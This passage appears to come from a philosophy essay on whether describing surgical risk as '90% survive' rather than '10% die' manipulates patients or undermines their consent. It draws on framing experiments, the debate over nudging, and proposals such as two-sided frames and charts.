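In the first experiment, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the two statements are equivalent. Just over half of the participants thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording, and the arguments made no significant difference. Participants were judging someone else's response, and the story drew attention to the doctor's choice of words, which makes it natural to think she was hinting at something.

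In the second, participants rated how lean ground beef was when it was described as "85% lean" and when it was described as "15% fat". Forty-five percent gave different ratings. When the experimenters put the two descriptions side by side and let people revise their ratings, 15% of the participants did so, mostly to make them match. Participants then rated how reasonable it was to judge the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had shown the effect gave an average of 6.4, and the others gave 3.3. After participants read both arguments, the averages were 6.6 and 4.4, and only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

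The third used a version of the disease problem. In the "saved" version, 71% of participants chose the sure programme, compared with 55% in the "die" version. About 20% of participants showed a framing effect, and they rated treating the versions differently at 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the rest rated it at 0.1. Arguments had almost no effect on these views. The experimenters counted only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, so the results may not hold for people who found the arguments difficult.

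These people did not clearly stand by their framing effects, since an average of 6.4 is barely on the "reasonable" side of neutral. People who have just given two different answers also have a motive to call that reasonable, much as participants in Mandel's experiment may have chosen the reading that made sense of their choice. McKenzie and colleagues add that different wordings of the arguments might have produced different results. Still, the experiments undermine Kahneman's claim that people who show framing effects wish they didn't.

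Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used another method and found that people often want to correct themselves. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, six abstract rules of rational choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants could let the rule determine their choice or choose for themselves, with real money at stake. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. When participants saw that they had broken a rule they had accepted, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

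Some of this may be because people follow any rule they have already accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this by including the opposite of each rule. Participants accepted these opposites only about 10% of the time, and when they did, they were less likely to change their choices to fit them than to fit the original rules. But in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested only the independence rule, participants were equally likely to change their lottery choices to fit the rule or its opposite, doing so in 31% of conflicts in each case.

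Nielsen and Rehbeck's six rules did not include description invariance. The closest was consistency, under which a person who chooses one lottery over another will always do so. Participants who had accepted this rule but broken it changed their choices to follow it in 79% of 52 cases. This suggests that people dislike giving different answers to what they see as the same question, but it is disputed whether participants in framing experiments see the two descriptions as the same question. It may also matter that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had endorsed a rule before they saw themselves break it, while McKenzie and colleagues' participants had made no such commitment.

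Surveys of this kind can't settle whether framing effects are mistakes, since people can be wrong about what is reasonable. But they are relevant to the complaint that the doctor's patient would disown his response if he understood it. Not all patients would, because some would see nothing wrong with their response.

### When the wording settles an open choice

If the patient's values favour refusing the operation and "90% survive" leads him to accept it, he has made a mistake, which is what the trickery account requires. A patient whose values don't rank the two options is a harder case. He may care about living longer and about avoiding an early death on the operating table, with no settled view of how much each should count. He knows that ten patients in 100 die, and his fear is within the range that such a risk warrants. He agrees after hearing "90% survive" and would have refused after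 hearing "10% die", and neither choice would be a mistake.

The doctor has still decided the matter. The patient's values didn't settle it, so something else had to, and that might have been his mood or a coin toss. But she chose her sentence to steer him toward the option she preferred, and a coin toss wouldn't have favored either option.

A defender of the trickery account could accept that she hasn't tricked the patient and say that she wronged him in some other way, perhaps by taking over a decision that was his to make. Or the defender could keep looking for a faulty mental state in the patient. He may now believe that the operation is the better option for him, and if his values leave the question open, that belief is false and her wording produced it. But another patient might realise that he could reasonably go either way, and agree to the operation because it sounds all right. To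 find a fault in him, the defender would have to say that it is a mistake to let the wording settle the choice, even when nothing he cares about would have settled it the other way.

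## When choosing a true frame counts as trickery

To show that the doctor has tricked her patient, a defender of the trickery account has to identify something wrong with what the patient believes, feels, attends to or wants. Each of these has its own standard, and the standards have different sources. For example, whether a belief is true depends on the facts, but what the patient ought to want is mostly up to him.

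### Four places to look for a fault

A patient who takes "90% survive" as exact has a true belief about the rate, but he may still draw a false conclusion from it. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, gives the example of a cash discount. If one shop advertises a discount for cash and another with the same prices warns of a surcharge for cards, most people wrongly conclude that the first shop is cheaper. Cohen calls this manipulation rather than deception because both owners gave accurate information. In his view, a deceiver gives people wrong information to reason from, while a manipulator can give them accurate information and still make them reason badly.

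Under the trickery account, a false belief is a fault however it came about. But Cohen's distinction does matter for patients who hear the number as a minimum. He counts a misleading implication as a falsehood if competent listeners would normally infer it. If competent patients normally hear "at least 90%", a doctor who exploits this deceives them even by his narrow definition. If only careless patients hear it that way, she manipulates rather than deceives them.

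An emotion is faulty when it doesn't fit the situation. Simkulet, in *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, imagines a doctor who describes the risks of rabies in such cuddly language that the patient isn't properly worried about dying without the vaccine. That patient is clearly too calm, but it is harder to say how frightened someone should be of an operation that kills one patient in ten, partly because the answer depends on what he would lose. A father of small children may have reason to be more frightened than a man who feels his life is complete. Even for one patient, the size of the risk and his own attachments probably justify a range of fear. Someone who finds "10% die" more frightening than "90% survive" could therefore be within that range both times, whereas if only one exact level of fear were right, he would have to be wrong at least once.

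Attention is faulty when a fact gets more or less of it than its importance to the decision warrants. How much attention ten deaths in 100 operations deserve depends on the alternative, and it may be far more than a tenth of the patient's attention. If 40 patients in 100 die without the operation, a patient who can think only about the ten who die during it is overlooking the greater risk of refusing it. If a drug works nearly as well and kills nobody, those ten deaths are the most important fact. The doctor probably knows more about the alternatives than the patient does, but the patient knows more about how much an extra year of life matters to him.

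Noggle takes the standard for desire from the person's own view of what he has most reason to do. Suppose the patient has decided that he would rather have a few fairly certain months with his family than risk them for a chance at several years. If "90% survive" makes him want the operation anyway, the doctor has tempted him, as a host tempts a dieter with cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes philosopher Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulators can wear down a person's resistance until he forms an intention that doesn't reflect his considered values. A doctor who repeated the survival rate at every appointment might do that. But if the patient's values leave the choice open, his desire for the operation doesn't fall short of Noggle's standard.

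### Whose standard decides

Doctors and patients can disagree about how much fear a risk deserves, and either can be wrong. Philosophers who accept the trickery account disagree about whose view decides whether a mental state is faulty. Noggle held in 1996 that the influencer's view decides, so a manipulator tries to move someone away from what the manipulator takes to be the ideal. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Jason Hanna argued in 2015 for an objective standard, under which the state or reason must actually be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks.

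Suppose a doctor believes that all patients are too frightened of surgery. She says "90% survive" to calm a man whose fear was about right, and he ends up less frightened than he should be. She hasn't manipulated him by Noggle's and Mills's standard, because she was trying to improve his state of mind, but she has by Hanna's.

Suppose a hospital pays a surgeon for each operation. He thinks his patient has good reason to be frightened, and he says "90% survive" to make the fear go away. In fact the patient was far too frightened, and the surgeon's words reduce the patient's fear to a sensible level. The surgeon acts manipulatively by his own standard, but he hasn't put the patient into an objectively faulty state.

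Judging manipulation by the influencer's own standard makes it resemble lying. A man who says a shop is closed when he thinks it is open has lied, even if the shop happens to have closed early. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* lists this parallel as one attraction of Noggle's definition, because it could explain why manipulation is wrong. The definition also lets us accuse the paid surgeon of manipulation without working out how frightened his patient ought to have been.

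Judging manipulation by the speaker's own standard excuses sincere zealots. A doctor who thought that no fear of surgery was ever justified could soothe every patient into agreeing and never manipulate anyone. A defender can reply that she is no more a manipulator than someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith is a liar. That is a fair reply about her honesty, but the patient has still lost a fear he ought to have had. Anne Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point. It seems best to use the doctor's own standard to judge whether she tried to trick her patient, and the objective standard to judge whether he was in a fit state to decide.

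The doctor in the original example may think the operation is right for her patient and have no opinion about his fear, but she also knows that "90% survive" and "10% die" report the same risk. If she thinks the difference in wording gives him no reason to agree, and picks the wording because he will respond to it anyway, she is relying on what she herself regards as a mistake. In Noggle's 2025 version of the account, a mistake in the patient's reasoning is enough to make this a trick, even if all his beliefs and feelings are as they should be. The truth of her sentence doesn't clear her, but she can be cleared if she expects him to hear her words, correctly, as a recommendation, if she thinks he is too frightened, or if she believes that either choice would be reasonable for him.

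### Framing for the patient's good

Under Barnhill's clause about self-interest, even a well-meaning doctor may be manipulating her patient, because misjudging the risk of surgery is typically bad for people. But we could also describe the patient's mistake as underestimating the risk of an operation that a competent doctor rightly recommends. That mistake may typically be harmless, or even help people by getting them to accept the operation. Both descriptions fit the patient, and the definition includes no rule for choosing between them.

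A more basic reason to doubt that self-interest belongs in the definition is that manipulation seems able to benefit its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution. What he does seems justified, yet it would have been better to help her without manipulation. That judgment makes sense only if he manipulated her even though it was for her good. Similarly, if the operation is good for the patient, that may help to excuse the doctor's choice of words, but it doesn't show that the choice wasn't manipulative.

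### Making a fact loom larger

Every frame makes something stand out, so if that alone were trickery, nobody could honestly describe an operation. Noggle's *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) sets a narrower test for nudges that give no new information but change how much something stands out. Such a nudge is manipulative if it makes a fact stand out more than its true relevance and importance to the decision warrant, but not if it merely highlights a true fact that matters to the decision. (The reference to *true* relevance sounds more like Hanna's standard than the one Noggle used in 1996.) Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs may tell a smoker nothing new, but they aren't a trick if he had been giving the damage too little thought.

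True information can fail Noggle's test. Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, discusses a doctor who tells a woman her risk of cancer and also how it compares with other women's. Cohen, who introduced the example, describes the doctor as adding relevant information. Blumenthal-Barby replies that the comparison influences people because it alarms them. Suppose the woman's risk is two in 1,000 and the average is one in 1,000. "Twice the average" is true and sounds alarming, but when she is deciding whether to take a drug with serious side effects, what matters most is that her risk is two in 1,000. If the comparison distracts her from that figure, the doctor has led her to give the comparison too much weight.

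The survival frame can also correct excessive fear. Suppose a patient's uncle died on the operating table. The patient knows that only 10 in 100 patients die during this operation, but he pictures his uncle whenever anyone mentions it, and he is about to refuse treatment that he would otherwise want. The doctor tells him that 90 in 100 survive. This draws more of his attention to the survivors, who had been getting less than they deserved. It isn't a trick by Noggle's test, nor is it one by Hanna's standard if the patient ends up with about the right amount of fear.

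Suppose we score fear from 0 to 10, the risk warrants a score between 4 and 6, and hearing "90% survive" lowers a patient's score by three points. A patient who starts at 9 drops to 6, which is within the range, but one who starts at 5 drops to 2, which is too low. A doctor who says "90% survive" to every patient therefore corrects some and misleads others. To defend the sentence as a correction, she needs some evidence that the particular patient is too frightened, and the framing experiments can't provide that.

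The doctor might also overshoot. If the sentence lowers the score by five points, a patient who starts at 8 ends at 3, slightly less frightened than he should be. On Noggle's view, as *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes it, a manipulator makes someone's attitudes conform *less closely* to the ideal than they otherwise would. This patient was two points above the acceptable range and is now one point below it, so by that definition the doctor hasn't manipulated him, even if she foresaw the result. That seems right, but the comparison is easy to abuse. If "10% die" would have terrified him, almost any other sentence looks like an improvement. She should compare the result with what a few minutes of honest explanation would have achieved.

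One might object that even a successful correction works in the wrong way, because the patient is calmed by the comforting word "survive" without noticing that he was exaggerating the danger. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, thinks that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and that a target can fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. That fits this patient if he agrees because of how the word sounds, but not if the word only weakens the influence of his uncle's death, so that he can weigh the risk as he would have without that memory. Noggle's early paper allowed vivid descriptions of starving children on similar grounds. Still, the doctor could tell the patient that he seems more frightened than the risk warrants, and ask him why. He might mention his uncle or give her a good reason for his fear.

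### Whether a framed patient has consented

If the doctor has tricked her patient into agreeing, we would expect something to be wrong with his agreement. Philosophers have argued about this since at least 2011. They call consent *valid* when it can make an operation permissible. A patient who agrees under threat hasn't given valid consent, and most bioethicists would say the same of one who agrees without knowing the risks.

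Hanna began his 2011 argument with a patient who would agree to surgery described one way and refuse it described another. He found it hard to believe that whether a surgeon may operate could depend on something as trivial as how she words the question. Both descriptions are relevant to the decision, so the patient seems both to have given up his right not to have surgery and to have kept it. Hanna concluded that consent may matter less than people think.

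Director replies to him in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that people often consent for trivial reasons. Someone may agree to sex partly because of a new partner's cologne. A customer may order the salad only because the waiter forgot to mention the steak, but it would be absurd for the waiter to refuse to bring the salad. If an irrelevant influence could invalidate consent, competent adults would lose their say over their own lives whenever they were irrational, which Director thinks only a paternalist could accept.

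This is a good answer to Hanna, but the standard may be higher in medicine than in restaurants. In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang notes that ignorance doesn't always invalidate consent. A bicycle shop can make a valid sale without telling the customer about the risk of injury, while a surgeon who kept quiet about the risks of an operation might not have obtained valid consent. Chwang suggests this is because medical decisions tend to have higher stakes and patients can't easily get the information for themselves. He thinks both reasons apply to framing. A patient who can't reason consistently is less likely to choose autonomously, just like one who doesn't know the facts, and a hospital can be expected to have someone who understands framing effects. So the bicycle shop can advertise that 90% of riders are satisfied, but a surgeon who describes an operation that way might not obtain valid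 consent.

Director thinks the same standard of consent applies in a clinic as in a shop. If a salesman says that 90% of his couches last more than five years, knowing that this will sell more of them than saying 10% don't, the customer's consent to the purchase is still valid. Doctors, unlike salesmen, have to act for their patients' good, but Director treats that as a separate duty. Chwang's bicycle case is the best reply, since it suggests that withholding the same information can leave consent valid in a shop but invalidate it in a hospital. Director can answer that doctors have a special duty to inform and that a frame satisfies it by leaving nothing out. That answer works for patients who take the figure as exact, but not for those in Yeo's argument, who take it as a minimum.

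Chwang's argument is weak where it assumes that a patient who responds to the wording is irrational. He considers the objection that a frame might change what people value, and answers that it would be irrational for them to change their values because of a word they have just seen. But if a patient's values don't settle the choice, he doesn't change them by agreeing after he hears "survive". He isn't ignorant of anything either, so the comparison with ignorance doesn't obviously cover him.

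The same patient is a problem for Chwang's proposal to eliminate the framing effect. Doctors could explain to patients how framing works, or ask them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and say which information mattered most to them. Chwang cites a study in which a questionnaire like this eliminated framing effects in medical decisions. Director points out that there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them, but writing such a list is a different exercise. Chwang himself raises a more serious worry, that a patient might agree under every wording if told to think like a scientist and refuse under every wording if told to think like an insurance agent. He replies that nobody has shown that this happens and that doctors could correct for this effect too. But if the patient's values don't rank the two options, we should expect it to happen,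 and making his answer consistent can't uncover a preference because he doesn't have one.

Cohen's 2013 defence of nudging starts from the fact that the patient actually agreed, while his refusal under the other wording is only hypothetical. Chwang objects that this would also validate the consent of a patient who knew nothing about the risks, since he actually agreed too. Blumenthal-Barby doubts that a preference someone else has induced is really the patient's own, and compares it to one that a meddling neurosurgeon implants. The comparison is strained, because no one resists a neurosurgeon's implant, whereas most people in the lung cancer experiment would apparently have made the same choice under either wording.

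Cohen also has an argument that doesn't depend on whose preference it is. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, he suggests that the purpose of informed consent is to protect patients from coercion and deception. On this view, a doctor who gives accurate data and threatens nobody has done what consent requires. But other things can spoil consent. Blumenthal-Barby gives the example of a physician who offers a patient $100,000 to choose one treatment over another, and Chwang mentions someone who takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeable mood to have sex. Neither has to deceive anyone. Cohen himself concedes, in the abstract of *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013), that nudging can improperly exploit cognitive weaknesses.

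Cohen's 2017 paper offers a better defence. The duty not to tell people falsehoods is negative, while any duty to make sure they judge soundly is positive, and positive duties are usually weaker. He points out that a company may sell tranquillisers as blue pills, knowing that people associate blue with calm, because a pill has to be some colour. But he allows that in some settings, what people owe each other can make a positive duty as strict as a negative one. Medicine is plausibly such a setting, since the patient relies on the doctor to help him understand his options. The doctor who picks "survive" because it will sway the patient is also doing more than failing to help him judge.

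Simkulet's argument comes closest to the trickery account, because it concerns what the patient feels. Informed consent requires understanding, and Simkulet thinks a patient who isn't as frightened or as hopeful as he should be doesn't fully understand his situation. If the doctor chose her words to prevent appropriate fear, she can't reasonably believe that the patient has given informed consent. Simkulet denies that appropriate framing is a nudge, because it helps the patient understand. Doctors may be required to use it, which would make the sentence to the man with the dead uncle part of proper disclosure.

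However, how patients feel about a risk doesn't always match how well they understand it. A stoical patient may know exactly what he stands to lose and feel very little fear, and it would be strange if he couldn't consent to surgery. Simkulet takes people's different reactions to two frames as evidence that they understand them differently, but a patient may also be calmer on Tuesday than on Monday without having learned or forgotten anything. His argument works best in extreme cases like the rabies patient, whose lack of concern is hard to explain unless he hasn't taken in that he will die.

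Simkulet also argues that nudging is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Gelfand (2022), in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, replies that even lies don't always invalidate consent. In one of his cases, a doctor can't get a man with cancer to take his illness seriously, so she tells him that chemotherapy will make him miserable and give him only three months. Once he listens, she admits that she exaggerated and says it will probably give him six to eight. He chooses chemotherapy, and his consent seems valid. But she corrected the falsehood before he decided. A doctor who used a frame would have to tell her patient, before he consented, that she had chosen the more cheerful description.

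Whether consent is valid is an imperfect test for trickery. A flatterer can trick someone into buying a couch, and the sale may still be valid. A patient who badly misunderstands the risk may fail to give valid consent even though nobody tried to trick him. Director's paper addresses the charge of trickery and takes it to mean that the doctor has induced a false belief. If she uses a frame to steer a patient towards an operation that is good for him by his own standards, he comes to believe that the operation is right for him, and that belief is true. This reading of the charge leaves out the emotions and patterns of attention that the trickery account was meant to cover.

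### Five cases

The table applies four versions of the account to a doctor who says "90% survive". In every case the patient takes the figure as exact and draws no false conclusion about the operation or her opinion of it. The sincere doctor wrongly thinks the patient is too frightened. The strategic doctor thinks the wording gives him no reason to agree, and uses it because it works. Her case appears twice, once where the wording leaves him with a fault and once where it doesn't. The corrective doctor rightly thinks the patient is too frightened, and the habitual doctor isn't trying to influence him.

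| Case | Doctor's own standard (Noggle 1996, Mills) | Objective standard (Hanna) | Barnhill's definition | False beliefs only (Director) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere frame; he ends up too little afraid | No trick | Trick | Trick, if the ideal is objective and the fault is typically bad for people | No trick |
| Strategic frame; he ends up too little afraid | Trick | Trick | Trick, if the fault is typically bad for people | No trick |
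| Strategic frame; his fear is reasonable and his values leave the choice open | Attempted trick | No trick, unless following the wording is itself a mistake | No trick, with the same exception | No trick |
| Corrective frame; his fear becomes reasonable | No trick | No trick | No trick | No trick |
| Habitual frame; he ends up too little afraid | No trick | No trick, because she didn't mean to influence him | Possibly a trick, because the definition doesn't mention intention | No trick |

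Many real doctors probably fall between the strategic doctor and the habitual one. Such a doctor has noticed that more patients agree when she gives the survival rate, so she gives it, and she has never asked whether the wording gives them a reason to agree. She doesn't knowingly offer them a bad reason, so she isn't a manipulator by Mills's definition. The philosopher Michael Klenk would probably call her one, because he defines manipulation as influencing people while disregarding whether one's method reveals reasons to them.

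## Whether any frame is neutral

The doctor has a defence that doesn't depend on her motives or on how frightened her patient ends up. She had to describe the operation in some words, and any words would have pushed him one way or the other. Since she couldn't avoid influencing him, she did it for his good. The defence has three premises:

1. A doctor who tells a patient about a risk has to use some wording.
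2. Every wording influences what patients choose.
3. Someone who can't avoid influencing a choice doesn't manipulate the chooser by picking the influence that serves him best.

If all three are true, a doctor who says "90% survive" because it leads patients to the better choice isn't manipulating them.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

Sunstein and Thaler made this line of thought famous, although they were answering the charge of paternalism rather than manipulation. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever food they come to first. She could arrange the food to make them as well off as possible, arrange it at random, try to make them obese, or give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend a random or harmful order, and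 they think she often can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on the order. They conclude that in such situations there is "no alternative to a kind of paternalism".

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, make the same argument about pensions. In one study, the share of new employees who joined their company's plan early on rose from 49% to 86% when the company enrolled them automatically. An employer needs some rule for people who do nothing, and since either rule affects how many people join, neither is more meddlesome than the other. Thaler and Sunstein add that making everybody say yes or no also has an effect, since it produces more members than leaving people out by default and fewer than automatic enrolment. Likewise, if someone told the doctor to give both the survival rate and the death rate, she could reply that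 this would be a third wording with its own effect.

However, Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalism" in two ways. They define a paternalistic policy as one that somebody selects with the *goal* of influencing people for their own benefit. But when they argue that paternalism is often unavoidable, they mean paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices". A cafeteria director who arranges the food by coin toss affects what people eat without trying to influence their choice. The doctor can't avoid affecting her patient, but she can avoid choosing her words for that effect. Her colleague avoids it when he gives survival rates from habit.

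A critic in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, accuses Thaler and Sunstein of exploiting a framing effect themselves. People tend to accept a situation as it is described to them, and Thaler and Sunstein describe paternalism as inevitable, then urge readers to "abandon the less interesting question" of whether to be paternalistic at all.

### The shove and the spray

Noggle, who wrote the entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers the defence with a story. Jones is riding to a job interview on a subway so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones.

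The story is a good reason to reject the third premise, because if unavoidable jostling doesn't excuse a deliberate shove, unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate influence either. But it doesn't show that the doctor has done anything wrong, since Jones hurts his rival for his own gain and could have stood still. Suppose instead that Jones can't get off the train without pushing a stranger to one side or the other, and he pushes him to the left because the door on the right is about to close on the stranger's coat. This push is acceptable because it helps the stranger and he would probably be glad of it, not because some push was inevitable. The doctor may be innocent for similar reasons, but she would have to show that her patient would be equally glad of her choice of words.

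The encyclopedia credits Renzo and the philosopher Thomas Douglas with similar arguments. Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, examines a version of the defence on which an intervention doesn't wrong people if it influences them only in ways that something else would have anyway. He imagines a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air to give customers a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Most people would think this wrongs the customers. But the spray only replaces some chemical influences on their appetites with others. How thirsty they feel, for example, already depends partly on a hormone in the brain, which is affected by how much salt was in their food. Douglas argues that if the defence justifies putting salad at eye level, it also justifies the spray.

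Moving the salad, like spraying the drug, is usually deliberate and usually pushes customers in a new direction, so a defender of nudges can't use either feature to distinguish the two. The drug's strength doesn't distinguish them either, since one can imagine a weak drug. Douglas thinks the most promising reply is that the spray interferes with people's bodies. But he suspects that the right to control one's body rests on a deeper right to control one's own life, which opponents of nudging say nudges violate.

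To adapt the example to the doctor, suppose she slips a mild sedative into her patient's tea before he decides, and it calms him exactly as much as the words "90% survive" would have done. His fear already depended on how he had slept and whether he had eaten breakfast, so the defence that some influence is inevitable would seem to excuse the sedative as well as the words. Unlike the sedative, the words also inform him of the risk. That is a good reason for her to say something, but not a reason to prefer "90% survive", because "10% die" would have informed him just as well.

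Douglas doesn't conclude that nudges are wrong. He leaves their defenders several responses, such as accepting the spray or admitting that some typical nudges do wrong people. The admission seems to give up less, because a defender can still justify particular nudges on other grounds. It is also compatible with a point Douglas quotes from Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, that deliberately shaping a choice "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if the person would have reasoned just as badly without it.

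### Four meanings of "neutral"

The lung cancer experiment doesn't establish that every wording influences choice. In it, 82% chose surgery when given survival figures and 56% when given mortality figures. The survival figures may have pushed people towards surgery, the mortality figures may have pushed them away from it, or both. To find out, we would have to compare each wording with a neutral one, and "neutral" can mean at least four things: that the wording has no effect on choice, that it leads people to choose as they would if fully informed, that it carries no hidden recommendation, or that it is the customary wording.

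An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose 100 patients are considering the same operation. Before they hear any figures, 70 are inclined to agree to it. After a long consultation about everything that matters to them, 60 would agree. The table shows how many would agree after each of four shorter descriptions.

| Description | Patients who agree | Who receives it | Sense in which it is neutral |
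|---|---|---|---|
| "90 in 100 survive" | 80 | Most patients, especially if their doctor favours the operation | Customary |
| "10 in 100 die" | 60 | Patients whose doctor is worried about the operation | Matches the informed choice |
| "90 survive and 10 die" | 70 | Patients whose doctor is undecided | Has no effect on how many agree |
| A chart | 75 | A few patients, whom a computer picks at random | Carries no hidden recommendation |

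Each description is neutral in only one of the four senses, so a doctor who wants to be neutral has to decide which sense matters.

Leaving patients' choices unchanged is a poor aim for a description of an operation. A patient who thought that half of all patients died should be more willing to have the operation once he learns that the true rate is lower. The total number of patients who choose the operation can also hide changes. If 70 would have chosen it before reading the description, the total would still be 70 if ten patients changed their minds in each direction.

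Matching the informed choice is a better aim, because the purpose of telling patients the risk is to help them make that choice. But Chwang doubts that any single frame could do this for everyone. Some people identify with their fear of losses and others with their hope of gains. If two patients would both refuse an operation after hearing "10% die" but agree to it after seeing a chart, perhaps only one of them really wants it. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that planners could copy what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly, but admit that this too might depend on the starting point. And if a patient's values don't rank the two options, there may be no single informed choice for a wording to match.

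Sunstein and Thaler go too far in the longer article when they say that if the arrangement of the food significantly affects what customers select, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". If an arrangement changes the choice of one customer in four, the other three may still have clear preferences. Neutral wording would matter less to patients like them, who would choose the same treatment however the doctor described it.

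A doctor can avoid implying a recommendation through her wording by letting a lottery or a printed leaflet determine it, or she can state her recommendation openly. But the word "survive" may still comfort a patient even if he learns nothing about her opinion from it.

Custom is the weakest standard of fairness. Thaler and Sunstein write that when paternalism seems to be absent, it is usually because the starting point looks so natural that most people don't notice its effects. If every doctor in a country gave only survival rates, the practice would seem neutral, but it might still lead thousands of patients to accept operations they would otherwise refuse. Custom does affect what patients infer, however, because they may wonder why a doctor has departed from it.

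Chwang also mentions a more basic worry, that giving a prognosis at all assumes it is better to live than to die. Most patients considering an operation would accept this.

### Giving both halves

An obvious way to be fairer is to use a two-sided frame, which states both halves of an outcome, such as "90 survive and 10 die". Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who wrote an influential book on informed consent, favoured giving patients all the relevant frames. The patient then doesn't have to work out the death rate, and he can't easily take either number as a minimum. Complete descriptions more than halved the framing effect in DeKay's experiment, though his participants made hypothetical choices between a sure option and a gamble.

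Chwang thinks two-sided frames don't solve the problem. He imagines a naturally pessimistic patient who becomes too hopeful, by her own standards, whenever she hears the word "survival". Adding the death rate wouldn't help her. A more general problem is that one figure has to come first. Hanna, like Franklin Miller and Luke Gelinas, suggested that patients might cling to whichever figure they hear first. If so, "90 survive and 10 die" and "10 die and 90 survive" are two new frames, and the doctor can still choose between them for their effect.

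Yeo replies that a 2008 study by Ellen Peters and Irwin Levin is evidence against order effects of this kind, and thinks we should treat frames as innocent until proven guilty. One study is not much to rely on, and a small order effect would be easy to miss. But the doctor can reduce her influence by giving both figures even if their order has some effect. Switching between the survival and mortality figures moved choices by 26 points in the lung cancer experiment. If changing the order of a two-sided frame moved them by five points, giving both figures would remove about four-fifths of her influence.

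She could give up control over the rest by tossing a coin to decide which half comes first. Sunstein and Thaler assume that nobody would want to arrange a cafeteria at random. They are probably right about food, since the director has good reasons to put the fruit before the desserts, but a doctor who wants to inform her patient without steering him has no such reason to prefer one order. The coin wouldn't protect him from an order effect, because he would still hear one half first. But she wouldn't have chosen the order to influence him, and if he knew about the coin, he would have no reason to take the order as a hint.

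### Counts, charts and dates

Advice on explaining risks often recommends replacing percentages with natural frequencies, or counts of people such as "10 in 100". Counts can make arithmetic easier, but a speaker still has to choose whether to count the people who survive or those who die. "90 in 100 survive" is as one-sided as "90% survive". The lung cancer experiment gave all its survival and mortality figures as patients per 100, and the wording still had a large effect.

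A pie chart shows both groups at once, so neither has to come first. Chwang cites a 2010 study by Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mirta Galesic as evidence that visual aids, especially pie charts, can eliminate framing effects. That would be useful, but it wouldn't prove that charts are neutral. Suppose researchers added a chart to both versions of the lung cancer problem and found that the same share of people now chose surgery in each, whether 82%, 56% or 69%. The framing effect would have disappeared in any of these cases, but at most one of the figures could be the share who would choose surgery if fully informed.

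Chwang's own objection is that a chart's colours might also affect the decision. One chart might show survivors in blue and deaths in red, and another might reverse the colours. If red attracts a patient's attention, he might agree after seeing one chart and refuse after seeing the other, and neither chart is obviously neutral. Chwang concludes that a chart is just another frame. Even so, if a chart eliminated the effect of the words, the doctor could no longer get more patients to agree by saying "survive" instead of "die", whatever effect the chart itself had.

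Even a two-sided description or a chart has to refer to some point in time. In the lung cancer figures, radiation has more survivors than surgery just after treatment and after one year, but fewer after five years. A doctor who favoured surgery could give only the five-year figures, and one who favoured radiation could give only the one-year figures, even if both said how many patients lived and how many died. These descriptions are not equivalent, because a patient can't work out the figures for one date from those for another. A doctor who leaves out the other dates withholds information, as Noggle's charities did when they kept quiet about their overhead. She can correct this by giving the figures for all three dates.

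The sentence "90% survive" gives no time period. In Sunstein and Thaler's version, 90% of patients are alive after five years. That might be true of a very safe operation for a disease that later kills some of the patients, or of an operation that kills one patient in ten straight away. A patient who cares most about seeing his daughter's wedding next month needs to know which it is.

A doctor has to choose how to group the possible outcomes, however much she tells the patient. Grüne-Yanoff points out that anyone who analyses a decision has to divide up the possibilities somehow. A weather forecaster can divide tomorrow into sunshine and no sunshine, or into sunshine, clouds, rain and snow. "Survive" covers both the patient who is home within a week and the patient who never leaves his bed again. The doctor could separate them, but she would then have to decide how ill a survivor must be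 to count as disabled.

Patient decision aids are leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. Under a checklist published in 2006 as part of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, their developers should present both positive and negative frames, such as survival and death rates. They should also state which population and period a rate describes, and use the same period and denominator when they compare options. A leaflet that followed these rules would be much fairer than "90% survive" alone, though its writer would still have to decide which rate to print first.

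### Hearing the other side

A patient may also hear the opposite frame from somebody else. In an experiment published in 2004, the political scientist James Druckman had some participants read a problem in one frame only. Others also read it in the opposite frame, or discussed it with people who had read that version. Druckman found that framing effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people encountered both frames.

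This is encouraging for politics, where speakers usually have opponents. Anyone who disliked the White House's announcement about booster shots could point out how many people had not received one. An official who picks a favourable frame in such a debate has less influence than single-frame experiments suggest, and citizens have less reason to complain that he has tricked them.

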